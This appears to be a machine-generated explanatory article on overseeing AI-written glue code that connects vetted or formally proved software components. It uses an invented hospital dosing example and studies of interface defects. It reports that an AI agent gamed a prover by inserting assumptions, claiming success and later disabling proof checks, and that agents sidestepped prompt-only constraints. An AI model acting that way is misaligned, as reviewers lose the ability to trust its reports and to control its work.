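# Overseeing AI-written code that connects vetted software components

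## Vetted components, glue code and the places where they meet

Programmers usually build a large program from existing pieces, such as a database or a login service, and write code that makes the pieces work together. Coding agents now write much of this connecting code. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read files, write code and run tests. Agents make code easier to produce, and *VeriBase* (2026) points out that this makes an old problem worse, because somebody still has to establish that the growing volume of software behaves correctly.

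One response is to have people check the important components thoroughly and let the agent write only the code that connects them. This may not make the finished system safer, because the connections can fail even when every component works correctly.

### The parts and their names

A component is a separately built piece of software that other code uses through an interface. Examples include databases and libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions. The interface consists of the requests a component accepts, the data each request must carry, and the answers that come back. A dose calculator might accept a drug name and a body weight and return a number of milligrams. Whoever writes code that uses the calculator needs to know those inputs and that output, but not how the calculator does the arithmetic.

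A vetted component is one that people have audited, certified or proved correct, or one with a long record of use. These forms of vetting differ greatly in strength. The Fuchsia operating-system project vets outside packages partly by grading their risk of "undefined behaviour" (roughly, operations whose outcome the programming language does not fix), from 0 for a package with no unsafe code to 4 for high risk. A good grade is not evidence that the package computes correct results. The strongest form of vetting is a machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies every step of a mathematical argument that the code matches its specification. *VeriBase* gives two well-known cases, the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that, whatever the method, the result holds only under stated conditions, which the rest of the system has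 to respect.

Some of those conditions belong in a contract, a statement of what a component requires from its caller (the code that makes the request) and what it guarantees in return. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, illustrates this with a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kilograms, the courier owes the customer nothing. Likewise, when a software caller breaks a requirement, the bug is in the caller, and the component need not do anything sensible. Meyer tells programmers not to check the same condition again inside the component, since redundant checks add complexity. This division of labour is reasonable between careful parties, but it relies heavily on the caller, which under the restriction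 is the part that nobody has vetted.

Glue code connects components by calling them, converting data between them, configuring them and handling their errors. The University of Ottawa's glossary defines *glue code* more narrowly, as code that connects reused commercial applications. A few lines that read a patient's weight from a database and pass it to a dose calculator would count as glue code in the wider sense.

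A seam is a place where two components meet. It includes the glue code there and each component's assumptions about the other, which may not appear in any code. The computer scientist David Parnas argued in 1971 that the connections between modules are the assumptions they make about each other. Many people thought of the connections as the calls and data that pass between modules, which Parnas called a "highly dangerous oversimplification", as *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (Colyer, 2016) recounts.

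A reader who works on the Hadoop file system answered Colyer's article with an example. Hadoop's code for writing files happened to work when several parts of a program wrote at once, though the official specification did not require this. The HBase database had come to depend on this behavior, and it broke when Hadoop added an encrypted version that behaved differently. The reader wrote that developers learn of such expectations when a new release goes out and something stops working.

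### What the agent may and may not do

Under the restriction, people draw up a list of approved components, and the agent writes only the glue code that connects them. The agent may read the components' documentation and call them, but it may not change their code, write replacements for them, or use components that are not on the list.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) proposes the arrangement in detail. Automated tools first check where a module came from and what it depends on. Human auditors then review its security, and the module runs in an isolated environment to see whether it behaves as expected. If it passes, it enters a catalogue with an assurance level and a machine-readable record that includes its contract and the valid range of each input. An AI agent can choose only from the catalogue, and its prompt contains the contracts of the modules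 it uses. The paper does not measure whether systems assembled this way fail less.

A looser version is already in use. OpenZeppelin publishes audited building blocks for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. (These are unrelated to Meyer's contracts.) The company has released instructions for coding agents to search the library first, import a match if there is one, extend it only at the points its designers provided, and write custom code as a last resort. OpenZeppelin also warns that agents decide for themselves when and how to use a related tool, and that people should review the output.

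Enforcing a limit on an agent is more effective than just telling the agent about it. *Constrain the Agent, Not the User* (Nadeau, 2026) describes building an emulator for an old games console with a coding agent. The model often sidestepped constraints that appeared only in prompts or specifications. Constraints worked better when enforced by the harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools.

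*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research agent that enforces limits on what the model can do. Ark copies the project into a temporary folder, and every tool that opens a file first checks that the path is inside that folder. Ark also always runs the same test command, which the model cannot change. A similar path check could let an agent read the vetted components but not write to them. For new packages, OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends an internal list of approved ones, partly because models suggest packages that do not exist.

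Neither barrier stops an agent from leaving the vetted dose calculator untouched and adding its own rounding rule to the glue code, a few lines after the call. File permissions can't prevent this, so somebody has to look for it.

### The case for the restriction

The simplest argument for building on vetted components is that people have less new code to review. David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, makes it in SC Media's *A roadmap for today's vibe coding* (2026). When an agent builds an application from scratch, the reviewer inherits its choice of libraries, its default settings and its handling of logins and secrets, including parts the reviewer never noticed. Mytton would let AI write scaffolding around validated components, but not new security mechanisms that the team can't verify. This is one practitioner's rule of thumb, and he sells security tools, but the reasoning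 doesn't depend on that, because nobody has to review a new login system if the agent never touches the existing one.

Careful audits also take a lot of work, which projects can share by reusing each other's audits. Mozilla designed *Cargo Vet*, a tool for projects in the Rust programming language, around the observation that people mostly skip auditing open-source packages because "it is too much work". The tool checks whether people the project trusts have audited its outside packages, and reports any audits that are missing. Someone who has audited one version of a package can inspect only the changes in the next. Google's *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) explains that the company's projects had been auditing the same packages several times over, and that it began to share its results publicly.

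Proofs cost even more. The seL4 proof covers about 10,000 lines of code, and Enyedi considers that kind of effort economically infeasible for the vast majority of modules. If an organisation can afford only a few proofs, it makes sense to prove components that many systems will use and then keep the agent from changing them.

The restriction should also leave a model with fewer ways to err. OpenZeppelin warns that an agent that has to supply a way of pausing a smart contract may write one from scratch, and so lose the testing and later security fixes that come with the library's version. An agent that must import the library's version cannot make that mistake, but it can still call the library wrongly. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a system that tries to prevent calls to invented, outdated or incompatible functions by telling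 the code-writing model to follow the import statements and usage patterns in the documentation. The system still treats the model's code as provisional and sends it to a compiler and a separate validation step. Even a call that follows the documentation exactly can pass the wrong data, such as another patient's weight.

Agents can now produce proved components too, so the supply is less of a bottleneck than it was. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), an agent built an interpreter for a 47-instruction processor design. It separated the pure logic from the code that interacts with the outside world, proved the logic correct with a proof assistant, and joined the two. The agent went beyond the restriction by writing the core as well as the glue, but the result has the same structure, with a proved core surrounded by unproved code.

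### Why errors might gather at the seams

These arguments don't address what happens when the components run together. In *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, a 2024 talk on cloud software, Xu and Sun say that individual systems are getting simpler and easier to test, while the interactions between them are getting more complex and error-prone. Formal descriptions of the interfaces between systems are scarce, and the talk lists no specification for what should happen when something goes wrong. Enyedi lists contracts that machines can check and people can read as an open research problem. This gap is a problem for the proposal because the agent is supposed to work from those contracts.

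A system may also contain a lot of glue code. Loukides (2021), in *Thinking About Glue*, repeats Marcel Weiher's claim that glue code is massive, that people consider it unimportant, and that it grows with the square of the number of things it joins. Loukides says only that the claim "feels right". The square reflects the number of possible pairs among *n* components, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so four components have 6 pairs and eight have 28. Few systems connect every pair, so this is the maximum number of pairwise connections. Splitting a system into more, smaller vetted components makes each one easier to check but raises that maximum.

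The agent may also have no way to find out what it needs to know. On another project, Nadeau had to combine several research prototypes, each with a different owner. The details of how they interacted were missing, or scattered across chat threads and half-remembered conversations, so a coding agent can read every file and still miss them. Bureš, Plášil and colleagues (2026), in *Component-based Development for the Era of AI Coding Agents*, see a similar problem in software for small devices, where failures often come from hidden assumptions about which part starts first or what data survives between calls. They want people and agents to write those assumptions into a specification before any code exists. Their evidence, which they call preliminary, is so far limited to one application with four components.

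So the restriction might remove errors, or it might mostly move them to the places where components meet. Finding a larger share of errors in those places would not show which had happened, because the share can rise while the total falls. Mytton's remark in the SC Media column about fast AI-assisted development, that speed "just changes where risk shows up", might also apply to vetted components.

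### A hospital ordering service

In an invented example, a hospital wants a service through which doctors and nurses order medication for delivery by infusion pump. The hospital already has four vetted components. A login provider confirms who is using the service. A patient-record database has access rules for each row, so that nurses see only the patients on their own wards. A dose calculator comes with a proof that it computes the right dose from a drug and a body weight in kilograms. A pump gateway passes orders to the bedside pumps. A coding agent writes about 1,200 lines of glue code to connect the four components and may not touch anything else.

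Any of the following could be in those 1,200 lines:

- The database holds weights in pounds, and the glue passes the number on as kilograms. A patient who weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms, gets the dose for someone of 154 kilograms.
- Nobody has weighed a new patient yet. The database stores the missing weight as −1, and the glue sends −1 to the calculator.
- The glue queries the database under its own all-powerful account and does not pass on the permissions of the nurse who is logged in. The nurse can now open any patient's record.
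- The gateway is slow to confirm an order. The glue sends the order again, and the pump delivers the drug twice.

Faults like those in the fictional hospital are plausible. *ECM Contracts* (2026) describes two robot modules whose data types match, so a type check accepts the combination. But one module gives an object's position relative to the robot's base and the other reads it as relative to the camera, so the robot computes the wrong location for the handover. Xu and Sun's talk describes a fault similar to the hospital's −1, in which a compressed file reports its size as −1, the data-processing system Spark requires a size of at least zero, and the job fails. The talk also describes a fault similar to the repeated order. The stream-processing system Flink requests computing resources, gets no response in time and sends the request again, and the system on the other side treats each retry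 as a new request until it is overloaded. For permissions, an example is OpenZeppelin's audited component for upgrading smart contracts, which deliberately leaves out the check on who may upgrade. Developers have to add the check themselves, and if they forget, anyone can replace the program.

Someone at the hospital has to decide whether the service may go live, using four audit reports, 1,200 lines of agent-written code and a limited number of reviewer hours. That person needs to know whether the restriction lowers the total risk, compared with letting the agent write the whole service, and what the reviewers should focus on.

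## Finding out what a component's audit covers

The person who has to approve the hospital's service starts with four audit reports, each valid only under certain conditions. The auditors never saw this hospital, so they can't have checked whether it meets those conditions. Someone has to read the reports to find out what the auditors assumed.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning keeps track of such conditions. Let *A* stand for everything the auditors assumed and *G* for what they concluded about the component. An audit shows that if *A* holds, then *G* holds. If *A* is false, *G* may not hold, just as Meyer's courier owes nothing for an overweight package. Anyone who wants to rely on *G* therefore also has to show that *A* holds, which in a larger system depends mostly on the glue code.

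*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to help prove that parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, are correct. One small example, simplified for the paper, is a function that finds the remainder after dividing a number by 3,329, using multiplications and a bit shift instead of a division. Its *A* is that the input is below 6,658. Its *G* is that the function finishes without an error and returns the right remainder.

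An input of 10,000 breaks the assumption, but the arithmetic still happens to give the right answer, 13. Every input up to 2,173,835 works. At 2,173,836, the function fails because the number to be subtracted is one larger than the input. A programmer who tried a few inputs above the limit would probably conclude that the limit didn't matter.

Inside the proved library, the proof of a function that calls this one can use its theorem only after showing that the input is below 6,658. Code outside the library, including glue code, doesn't have to meet this requirement. Ho and colleagues trust, among other things, that code using the library "complies with its pre-conditions".

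One component's guarantee can also supply another's assumption. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that AI agents wrote and then proved can never crash, under a model of the processor and operating system. The engine's compiler turns a program into simple instructions, and its interpreter runs them without checking them again. This is safe because the agents proved that the compiler produces only well-formed instructions, which is what the interpreter's proof assumes. The hospital has no such proof connecting its calculator to its pump gateway. The calculator returns milligrams, the gateway needs an amount in its own unit, and only the glue converts between them.

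Code based on a correct theorem can still be insecure if it doesn't check one of the theorem's assumptions. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes such a bug in a library for OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The library performs a pairing check, a test that some digital signatures depend on. The full test is slow, so the library used a shortcut from a research paper. The party making the claim supplies two numbers, *c* and *u*, and the library checks that *f* × *u* equals a fixed power of *c*, where *f* is the value under test. The shortcut is sound only if *u* comes from a restricted set of numbers, which the library never checked. An attacker could therefore set *c* to 1 and *u* to 1/*f*, which makes both sides equal 1 for any *f*. Adding three comparisons fixed the bug.

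zkSecurity sells the AI auditor that found this bug. Its advice makes sense regardless: when reviewing one module of a complex system, record what the module assumes and what it leaves to its callers.

### The dose calculator's assumptions

Suppose the calculator's proof covers every drug in its dosing table and every weight from 0.5 to 300 kilograms. For those inputs, the calculator returns a dose in milligrams equal to the drug's rate in the table times the weight. The examples below use an invented drug with a rate of 2 milligrams per kilogram.

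| Assumption | Must the glue secure it? | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The weight is in kilograms | Yes | A patient of 154 pounds gets 308 mg instead of 140 mg |
| The weight is between 0.5 and 300 | Yes | The proof does not apply; for a weight of −1 the formula gives −2 mg |
| The weight belongs to the patient named in the order | Yes | The patient gets a correct dose for someone else |
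| The drug code has the same meaning in the order and in the dosing table | Yes | The patient gets one drug at another drug's dose |
| The rates in the dosing table are medically right | No, the pharmacy must | Every order for that drug is wrong |
| The compiler and processor behave as the proof's model of them does | No, the supplier and the hospital's IT department must | The proof may not describe the program that runs |

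A program can easily check the range but not the unit, because 154 is a valid number of kilograms. A range check catches a weight given in pounds only when the number is above 300, so it misses the mistake for everyone who weighs less than about 136 kilograms.

The row about the patient's identity is the easiest to overlook. The calculator never receives a patient's name, so the proof contains nothing about patients, and a reviewer could read the whole contract without finding this assumption. The assumption comes from how the hospital wants to use the number.

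### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence on how assumptions like these fail. The researchers looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three are research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several computers. The proofs cover the protocols, the rules that keep the copies consistent when messages arrive late or computers crash. A thin layer of ordinary, unverified code, which the researchers call the shim layer, serves as glue code by sending the messages and writing to disk.

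The researchers read the code and documentation, wrote down what each system seemed to assume, and tried to break those assumptions. They built a fuzzer, a tool that subjects a program to large numbers of unusual inputs or conditions, and used it to duplicate and reorder network messages, interrupt disk writes and fake operating-system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked for bugs already known from systems without proofs. They spent more than eight months on this and searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols.

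They found 16 bugs, which Fonseca and colleagues sort by where they lay.

| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A Chapar server applies an old update again when the network duplicates a message |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification does not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once |
| Auxiliary tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
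| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The shim-layer bugs are ordinary programming mistakes. Verdi's code assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, but it may return only part of one. Chapar's duplicate message resembles the hospital's repeated pump order. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang, which people tend to notice. A worse bug in Verdi was silent. If the operating system briefly failed to open a file of saved data during a restart, the server treated the file as missing and answered as if the earlier operations had never happened.

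One of the 11 complicates the count of zero, because Verdi crashed in a function that a tool had generated from proved code. The function ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's results but not how much memory it needed.

IronFleet discarded duplicate requests, but the researchers disabled this by changing seven lines, and the program still passed the proof checker. IronFleet's developers disputed that this showed a bug in their specification. They said they had never meant it to cover duplicates, and that the application built on top could discard them. Both positions are reasonable, but an application programmer who relied on the modified library to discard duplicates would have ended up with a system that didn't discard them.

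The tool bugs are more alarming because they could make the proof meaningless. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed at startup. The build tool stopped reading the output before the crash message and reported that every program had passed, including programs with false assertions.

Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample. The researchers also concentrated on the systems' own source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in the other software that the proofs rely on. They found evidence that the proofs had worked, however. In a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because those systems are bigger and have far more users. The 12 protocol bugs were about 2% of the 555 reports, while 390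 reports concerned storage or management tools. Even a perfect proof of the protocol would not have prevented most of the reported bugs.

### Code that AI agents wrote and proved

People wrote the three systems that Fonseca's team studied. Programmers have since tested code that agents wrote and proved.

One such program is lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives its main theorem: for any data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original data. The theorem assumes this size limit, so callers have to respect it. The theorem would also hold for two functions that returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't show by itself that the output is in zlib's format. The agents also ran zlib's test suite, which the program passed.

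In April 2026 a programmer removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing in the code revealed the proofs, and had a Claude agent attack what was left. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports 105,823,818 fuzzing runs over about 19 hours. The agent found no memory faults in the proved code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- The code that opens ZIP archives reads a size from the file and asks for that much memory without comparing it to the size of the actual file. A 156-byte file that claims to hold several exabytes crashes the program. Nobody had proved anything about this code.
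- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, adds 24 bytes to each such request. For a request near the largest number a 64-bit computer can hold, the sum wraps round to about 23, so the program gets a tiny piece of memory and then reads far more data into it.

A malicious ZIP file can reach the runtime bug through the same unchecked size. If the archive code had compared the claimed size with the real one, it would have blocked both attacks, though other Lean programs would still have had the runtime bug. A hospital that read "lean-zip is verified" in an audit summary would need to check whether it planned to use the compression functions or the archive reader.

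The lean-zip proofs left out whole pieces of code, but a proof can also cover code without covering the property that matters. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software from the German company secunet. AI agents wrote nearly all of it in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language made for proofs. The prover passed all 49,280 proof obligations, the separate statements it had to establish, but two serious mistakes remained in the software.

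The agent made one of these mistakes in SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers. The SSH standard computes each session key by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The opening exchange still appeared to work because it depends on only one of the swapped values. An interoperability test with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, exposed the mistake when decryption went wrong on the first encrypted packet. Testing two copies of the agent's program against each other would have missed it, because both would have computed the same wrong keys.

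The other mistake was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published correct results, had passed for the smallest size but revealed the mistake when run on the larger ones.

For both modules, the prover had proved only that the code would run without errors such as overflows or reads beyond the end of an array. Swapping two values in a hash causes no such error, so the total of 49,280 is little help to someone who wants to use the SSH module. Philipp's list of the strongest guarantee for each module is more useful, and it shows that none of the protocol modules has been proved to follow its protocol. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for another kind of cryptographic software, warns similarly that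 two verification results may rest on very different assumptions.

The agent also cheated at one point by adding commands that made the prover assume obligations the agent couldn't prove, then reporting success. A human reviewer noticed and made a rule against this, but the agent later switched off proof checking for parts of the code instead. Because there can be legitimate reasons to switch it off, Philipp relies on people to review each case.

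An agent can also make the same mistake in its code and in the assumptions behind the proof. This happened twice in the JavaScript engine that Ebner describes. The engine ignored the possibility that a request to refresh the processor's instruction cache might fail, and the agent's model of the processor had no instruction cache. The engine also had room for only 48 bits of each memory address, and the model assumed that Linux never assigns high addresses. The proof succeeded both times. Ebner then asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both problems within minutes. After Ebner's agents corrected the assumptions, the proofs failed where the code needed fixing.

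### Proofs that nobody ran

A published proof is no use if the checker skips it. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two related cryptographic libraries whose makers advertise formal verification. Nine were in unproved code and four in the specifications and proofs. In one of the four, a lemma (a supporting step in a proof) states that certain 12-bit numbers (which can be as large as 4,095) always fit into a single bit. No checker would accept this. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains that the project's default settings skipped the slow proofs, including this one, while its documentation listed the module as fully verified.

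Kobeissi runs Symbolic Software, which was in an angry public dispute with the makers of libcrux, and the article's tone reflects that, but anyone can check the lemma. In two of the other cases the specification was wrong, and users were safe only because the running code didn't follow it.

The two sides agree on where most bugs turn up. Bhargavan (2026), writing for the makers in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that over a decade bugs kept appearing in "platform stubs, API wrappers, interface code" while large proved components stayed free of them. Bhargavan also counts two specification errors in nine years of use of HACL*, an older proved library.

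### Defects inside vetted components

Most vetted components have not been proved correct and are trusted because of review, testing and long use. In 2026 AI systems searched many of these components for bugs and found plenty, so the components are a concern as well as the code that connects them.

The library curl, which programs use to transfer data over the internet, is one of the most heavily tested pieces of C code. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reviews 45 vulnerability reports that an Anthropic service made in November. Stenberg, who leads the project, and the other maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 reports described ordinary bugs, and three described things that weren't bugs. The last was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg adds that no user had run into most of these problems.

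*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that in May an Anthropic model analysed 178,000 lines of curl's code and found one vulnerability. The report drew other bug hunters to curl, and AISLE (2026), a company that sells an AI bug finder, says that a later release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. In August Stenberg wrote that the Anthropic model and an OpenAI tool found nothing more. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that AISLE's system found six more vulnerabilities within days. AISLE has an interest in telling this story, but the sequence shows that a clean scan is weak evidence that a component has no vulnerabilities.

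Some of the bugs found that year were much more serious than curl's. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of websites. The flaws had existed for decades and let an attacker take over a server without a password. Researchers used an OpenAI model to help find them.

Whether a defect in a component matters can depend on how the glue code calls it. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes a model that tested the original zlib and found several bugs serious enough to report privately to the maintainers. The model also found a crash but set it aside, because a program would have to call zlib in an extremely unlikely way to cause it. That judgement is sensible for existing programs, but it is less reassuring when an agent has just written new code that calls zlib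 and nobody has checked those calls.

### From an audit report to a list of owners

The approver can turn each report into a list of assumptions of use, the conditions that must hold in the hospital for the audit to remain valid. Each assumption needs an owner, a person or team who can make it true and will find out if it stops being true. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) assigns this kind of responsibility for a tool that verifies monitoring software. The tool relies on assumptions about certain functions that users supply, and the paper makes those users responsible for meeting them.

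The following order works for a proof, a security review or a certificate.

1. Write down the exact version, settings and hardware that the auditors examined, and compare them with what the hospital will install. Safety standards have their own rules for reusing a component in a new setting, which come up again at approval.
2. State the guarantee in one sentence for each part of the component that the glue will call. "Runs without memory errors" and "returns the right dose" are different guarantees. Mark any part that the auditors left out, as the lean-zip proofs left out the archive reader.
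3. Check that the evidence exists. For a proof, run the checker with nothing skipped, and search for statements that it was told to assume. For a security review, find out the date and what the reviewers looked for.
4. Copy out every condition in the report. Then look for conditions that aren't there, by asking about units, missing values, repeated or lost messages, failed system calls, memory limits, and whose permissions apply. Someone other than the component's author should do this, and a different AI model can help. Models can also draft contracts, but these are often too weak to exclude a bad caller.
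5. Give each condition an owner and write down how the owner will know that it holds. The owner should be a person even where an agent writes the code.

For the hospital, part of the finished list might look like this:

| Component | Assumption of use | Owner | How the owner knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login provider | The glue rejects expired logins | Glue reviewer | Tries an expired login on every kind of request |
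| Patient-record database | Each query runs with the permissions of the nurse who is logged in | Database administrator | Gives the glue's own account no right to read patient records |
| Dose calculator | The weight is in kilograms and between 0.5 and 300 | Glue reviewer | Reads the conversion and the range check |
| Dose calculator | The dosing rates are medically right | Chief pharmacist | Signs off each new version of the table |
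| Pump gateway | A repeated request carries the same order number as the original | Glue reviewer | Delays a confirmation in a test and counts the doses |
| Pump gateway | The pumps run the software version that the auditors tested | Medical-equipment team | Compares versions after every pump update |

Some entries need information from a second person. The glue reviewer can check that the code converts pounds to kilograms, but first has to know that the database stores pounds. The database's audit was about access rules and doesn't mention units, so the database administrator has to find out, perhaps by asking the wards how they enter weights. Until then, the calculator's proof can't show that the doses the service sends to a pump are correct.

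## Listing the interfaces and the ways they fail

The approver has sorted the conditions in the audit reports by component, but some dangers don't come from any single component. In the mix-up over pounds and kilograms, for instance, the database and the calculator both work correctly. To find problems like this, somebody has to go through the connections one at a time and ask how each could fail.

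The mix-up is an interface defect, a fault in how components connect rather than inside any one of them. Researchers have counted such defects in human-written software since at least the early 1980s. Their counts give a rough idea of how many to expect, but the individual cases are more useful because they show what to look for.

### How common interface defects are

In published studies, interface faults make up from under a fifth to over two-thirds of all defects. The highest figure, 68%, comes from Perry and Evangelist's *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* (1987), which completed their work on a large real-time system (one that must respond within strict time limits). Basili and Perricone's *Software Errors and Complexity* (1982) reports that interface faults were the largest class, at 39%, in a medium-sized satellite project. Perry and Stieg's *Software Faults in Evolving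 a Large, Real-Time System* (1992) cites both figures and adds 49% from their own survey at AT&T.

*An Analysis of Errors in a Reuse-Oriented Development Environment* (Thomas, Delis and Basili, 1997) reports the lowest share of interface errors, 17.5% of 916 errors in seven simulators that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center built. The rest were mistakes in logic, calculation or data, which mostly lie inside components.

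| Study | Software | What counted as an interface defect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and Evangelist | A large real-time system | A fault involving something outside the module that the module uses | 68% of faults |
| Perry and Stieg | One release of a system with over a million lines | The same, applied to 22 types of fault | 49% of design and coding faults |
| Basili and Perricone | A medium-sized satellite project | The same | 39% of errors |
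| Thomas and colleagues | Seven simulators | An error that developers marked "internal interface" or "external interface" on a form | 17.5% of errors |

The 68%, 49% and 39% figures are based on the same definition of interface faults, which Perry and Stieg give as faults associated with "structures existing outside the module's local environment but which the module used". A module is a unit of code within a program, usually much smaller than one of the hospital's components. Two modules that the same programmer wrote in the same week can have an interface fault between them, so these figures cover far more than faults between separately built products.

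Even researchers who share a definition have to decide which faults fit it. Perry and Stieg asked developers to assign each fault to one of 22 types, then treated six types as implementation faults and the other 16 as interface faults. Some of the 16, such as "interface complexity" and "unexpected dependencies", clearly belong there. But the 16 also include race conditions (mistakes in coordinating access to shared data) and faults in error handling, resource allocation, and the design and use of data structures, all of which can occur within a single module. Counting these as implementation faults would lower the share of interface faults from 49% to about 37%.

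The survey is also limited to design and coding faults, which made up 29% of the problem reports for that release. Developers answered voluntarily and from memory, up to nine months after fixing a fault, and management did not allow the researchers to check the answers. Developers did not return about a third of the questionnaires.

Thomas and colleagues used forms that listed six types of error, including "data value" and "internal interface". A developer who found a weight in pounds where the program needed kilograms could reasonably have chosen either. Data errors, which made up 41.6% of the total, may therefore include some faults that Perry and Stieg would have called interface faults.

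Some researchers sorted errors by cause, so their results don't show what share occurred at interfaces. Colyer (2017), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, summarises a 1993 paper by Lutz on two NASA spacecraft. During integration and system testing, the teams found 87 safety-related software errors in Voyager and 122 in Galileo. Lutz traced such errors most often to the requirements, and a wrong requirement can cause faults inside a module as easily as in its connections. It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022) presents a 1991 analysis of about 700 errors in four commercial measurement and control products. The analysis identified four main ways in which errors arose, two of which were misunderstandings of hardware or software interface specifications.

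In Perry and Stieg's survey, 80% of the faults that developers blamed on incomplete or missing requirements were interface faults. Interface faults made up 49% of all faults but took 56% of the estimated repair effort.

### Why a defect share can mislead

Suppose 40% of a system's defects are in its glue code. If glue makes up 40% of the code, it is no worse than the rest. If glue makes up 2% of the code, its defects are 20 times as dense as the system's average. The 40% is a defect share, the fraction of all defects found in one part of a system. Defect density is the number of defects per thousand lines in that part. The two are related as follows:

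density of the part ÷ density of the whole system = share of defects ÷ share of code

Perry and Stieg don't report a share of code for any of their three figures. It's not clear what that share would be, since under their definition an interface fault can be in any line that uses something outside its own module. So the 68% figure alone doesn't show whether defects are concentrated at interfaces.

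Thomas and colleagues report how much code they examined, broken down by where it came from and measured in statements (single instructions in the program) instead of lines. The last column below follows from their other figures.

| Origin of the code | Share of code | Share of errors | Errors per 1,000 statements | Interface errors as a share of errors | Interface errors per 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
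| New | 36.5% | 62.7% | 13.0 | 14.1% | 1.8 |
| Reused with more than 25% changed | 7.2% | 13.5% | 14.0 | 17.7% | 2.5 |
| Reused with less than 25% changed | 17.8% | 17.5% | 7.4 | 31.2% | 2.3 |
| Reused unchanged | 38.5% | 6.3% | 1.2 | 12.1% | 0.2 |

Interface errors make up 14.1% of the errors in new code and 31.2% of those in lightly changed code. The share is higher largely because lightly changed code has far fewer errors overall; its density of interface errors is only about a quarter higher. In code that developers reused unchanged, interface errors make up a similar share to that in new code, but their density is less than a tenth as high.

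The last row is encouraging for anyone who wants to build on existing components, but the low density of errors in unchanged components doesn't show that the code around them was safe. The forms recorded which modules developers had to correct, so if new code called a reused component wrongly and developers fixed the new code, the error would count against the new code. Errors in unchanged components were also harder to fix, with about 22% taking more than a day to correct, compared with 10% in new code.

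### Failures between systems that each work as specified

These studies mostly concern modules within one program, but the hospital is connecting separately built products. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) examines how such products fail together. It counts a failure only if two independent systems interacted and neither was faulty by its own specification, so auditing either system alone against its specification would not have revealed the problem. It leaves out cases in which one system went down and the other couldn't handle the outage.

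The researchers first read 55 public incident reports from the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and judged that 11 of the incidents (20%) were failures of this kind. These outages lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight of them also disrupted other services. In one case at Google, a monitor that was no longer registered reported a usage of 0 for the system that handles user IDs. The quota system, which sets how much computing capacity each service gets, treated the 0 as the expected load and cut the ID system's capacity, causing an outage that affected YouTube and Gmail.

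Cloud companies typically publish reports only on their most severe incidents and leave out most of the technical detail. The 20% is therefore a rough estimate for severe outages, and the share among ordinary failures could be quite different.

Tang and colleagues studied seven open-source systems that companies often run together. Spark and Flink process data; HDFS, Hive and HBase store it; Kafka carries streams of messages; and YARN divides a cluster of computers among jobs. The researchers collected 1,428 serious, resolved issues whose titles or summaries named at least two of these systems. In a random sample of 360, they found 120 failures that fit their definition. Because the search covered only issues naming at least two systems, these failures can't be used to estimate what fraction of all failures happen between systems, but they do show what such failures look like.

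The researchers sorted the failures by type of interaction. The data plane covers reading and writing data, the management plane covers configuration and monitoring, and the control plane covers scheduling, resource allocation and coordination.

| Plane | Failures | Root causes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 61 (51%) | Wrong assumptions about how an operation behaves (18), operations that one side didn't support (15), conflicting data types (12), different unwritten conventions (9), special values that the two sides read differently (7) |
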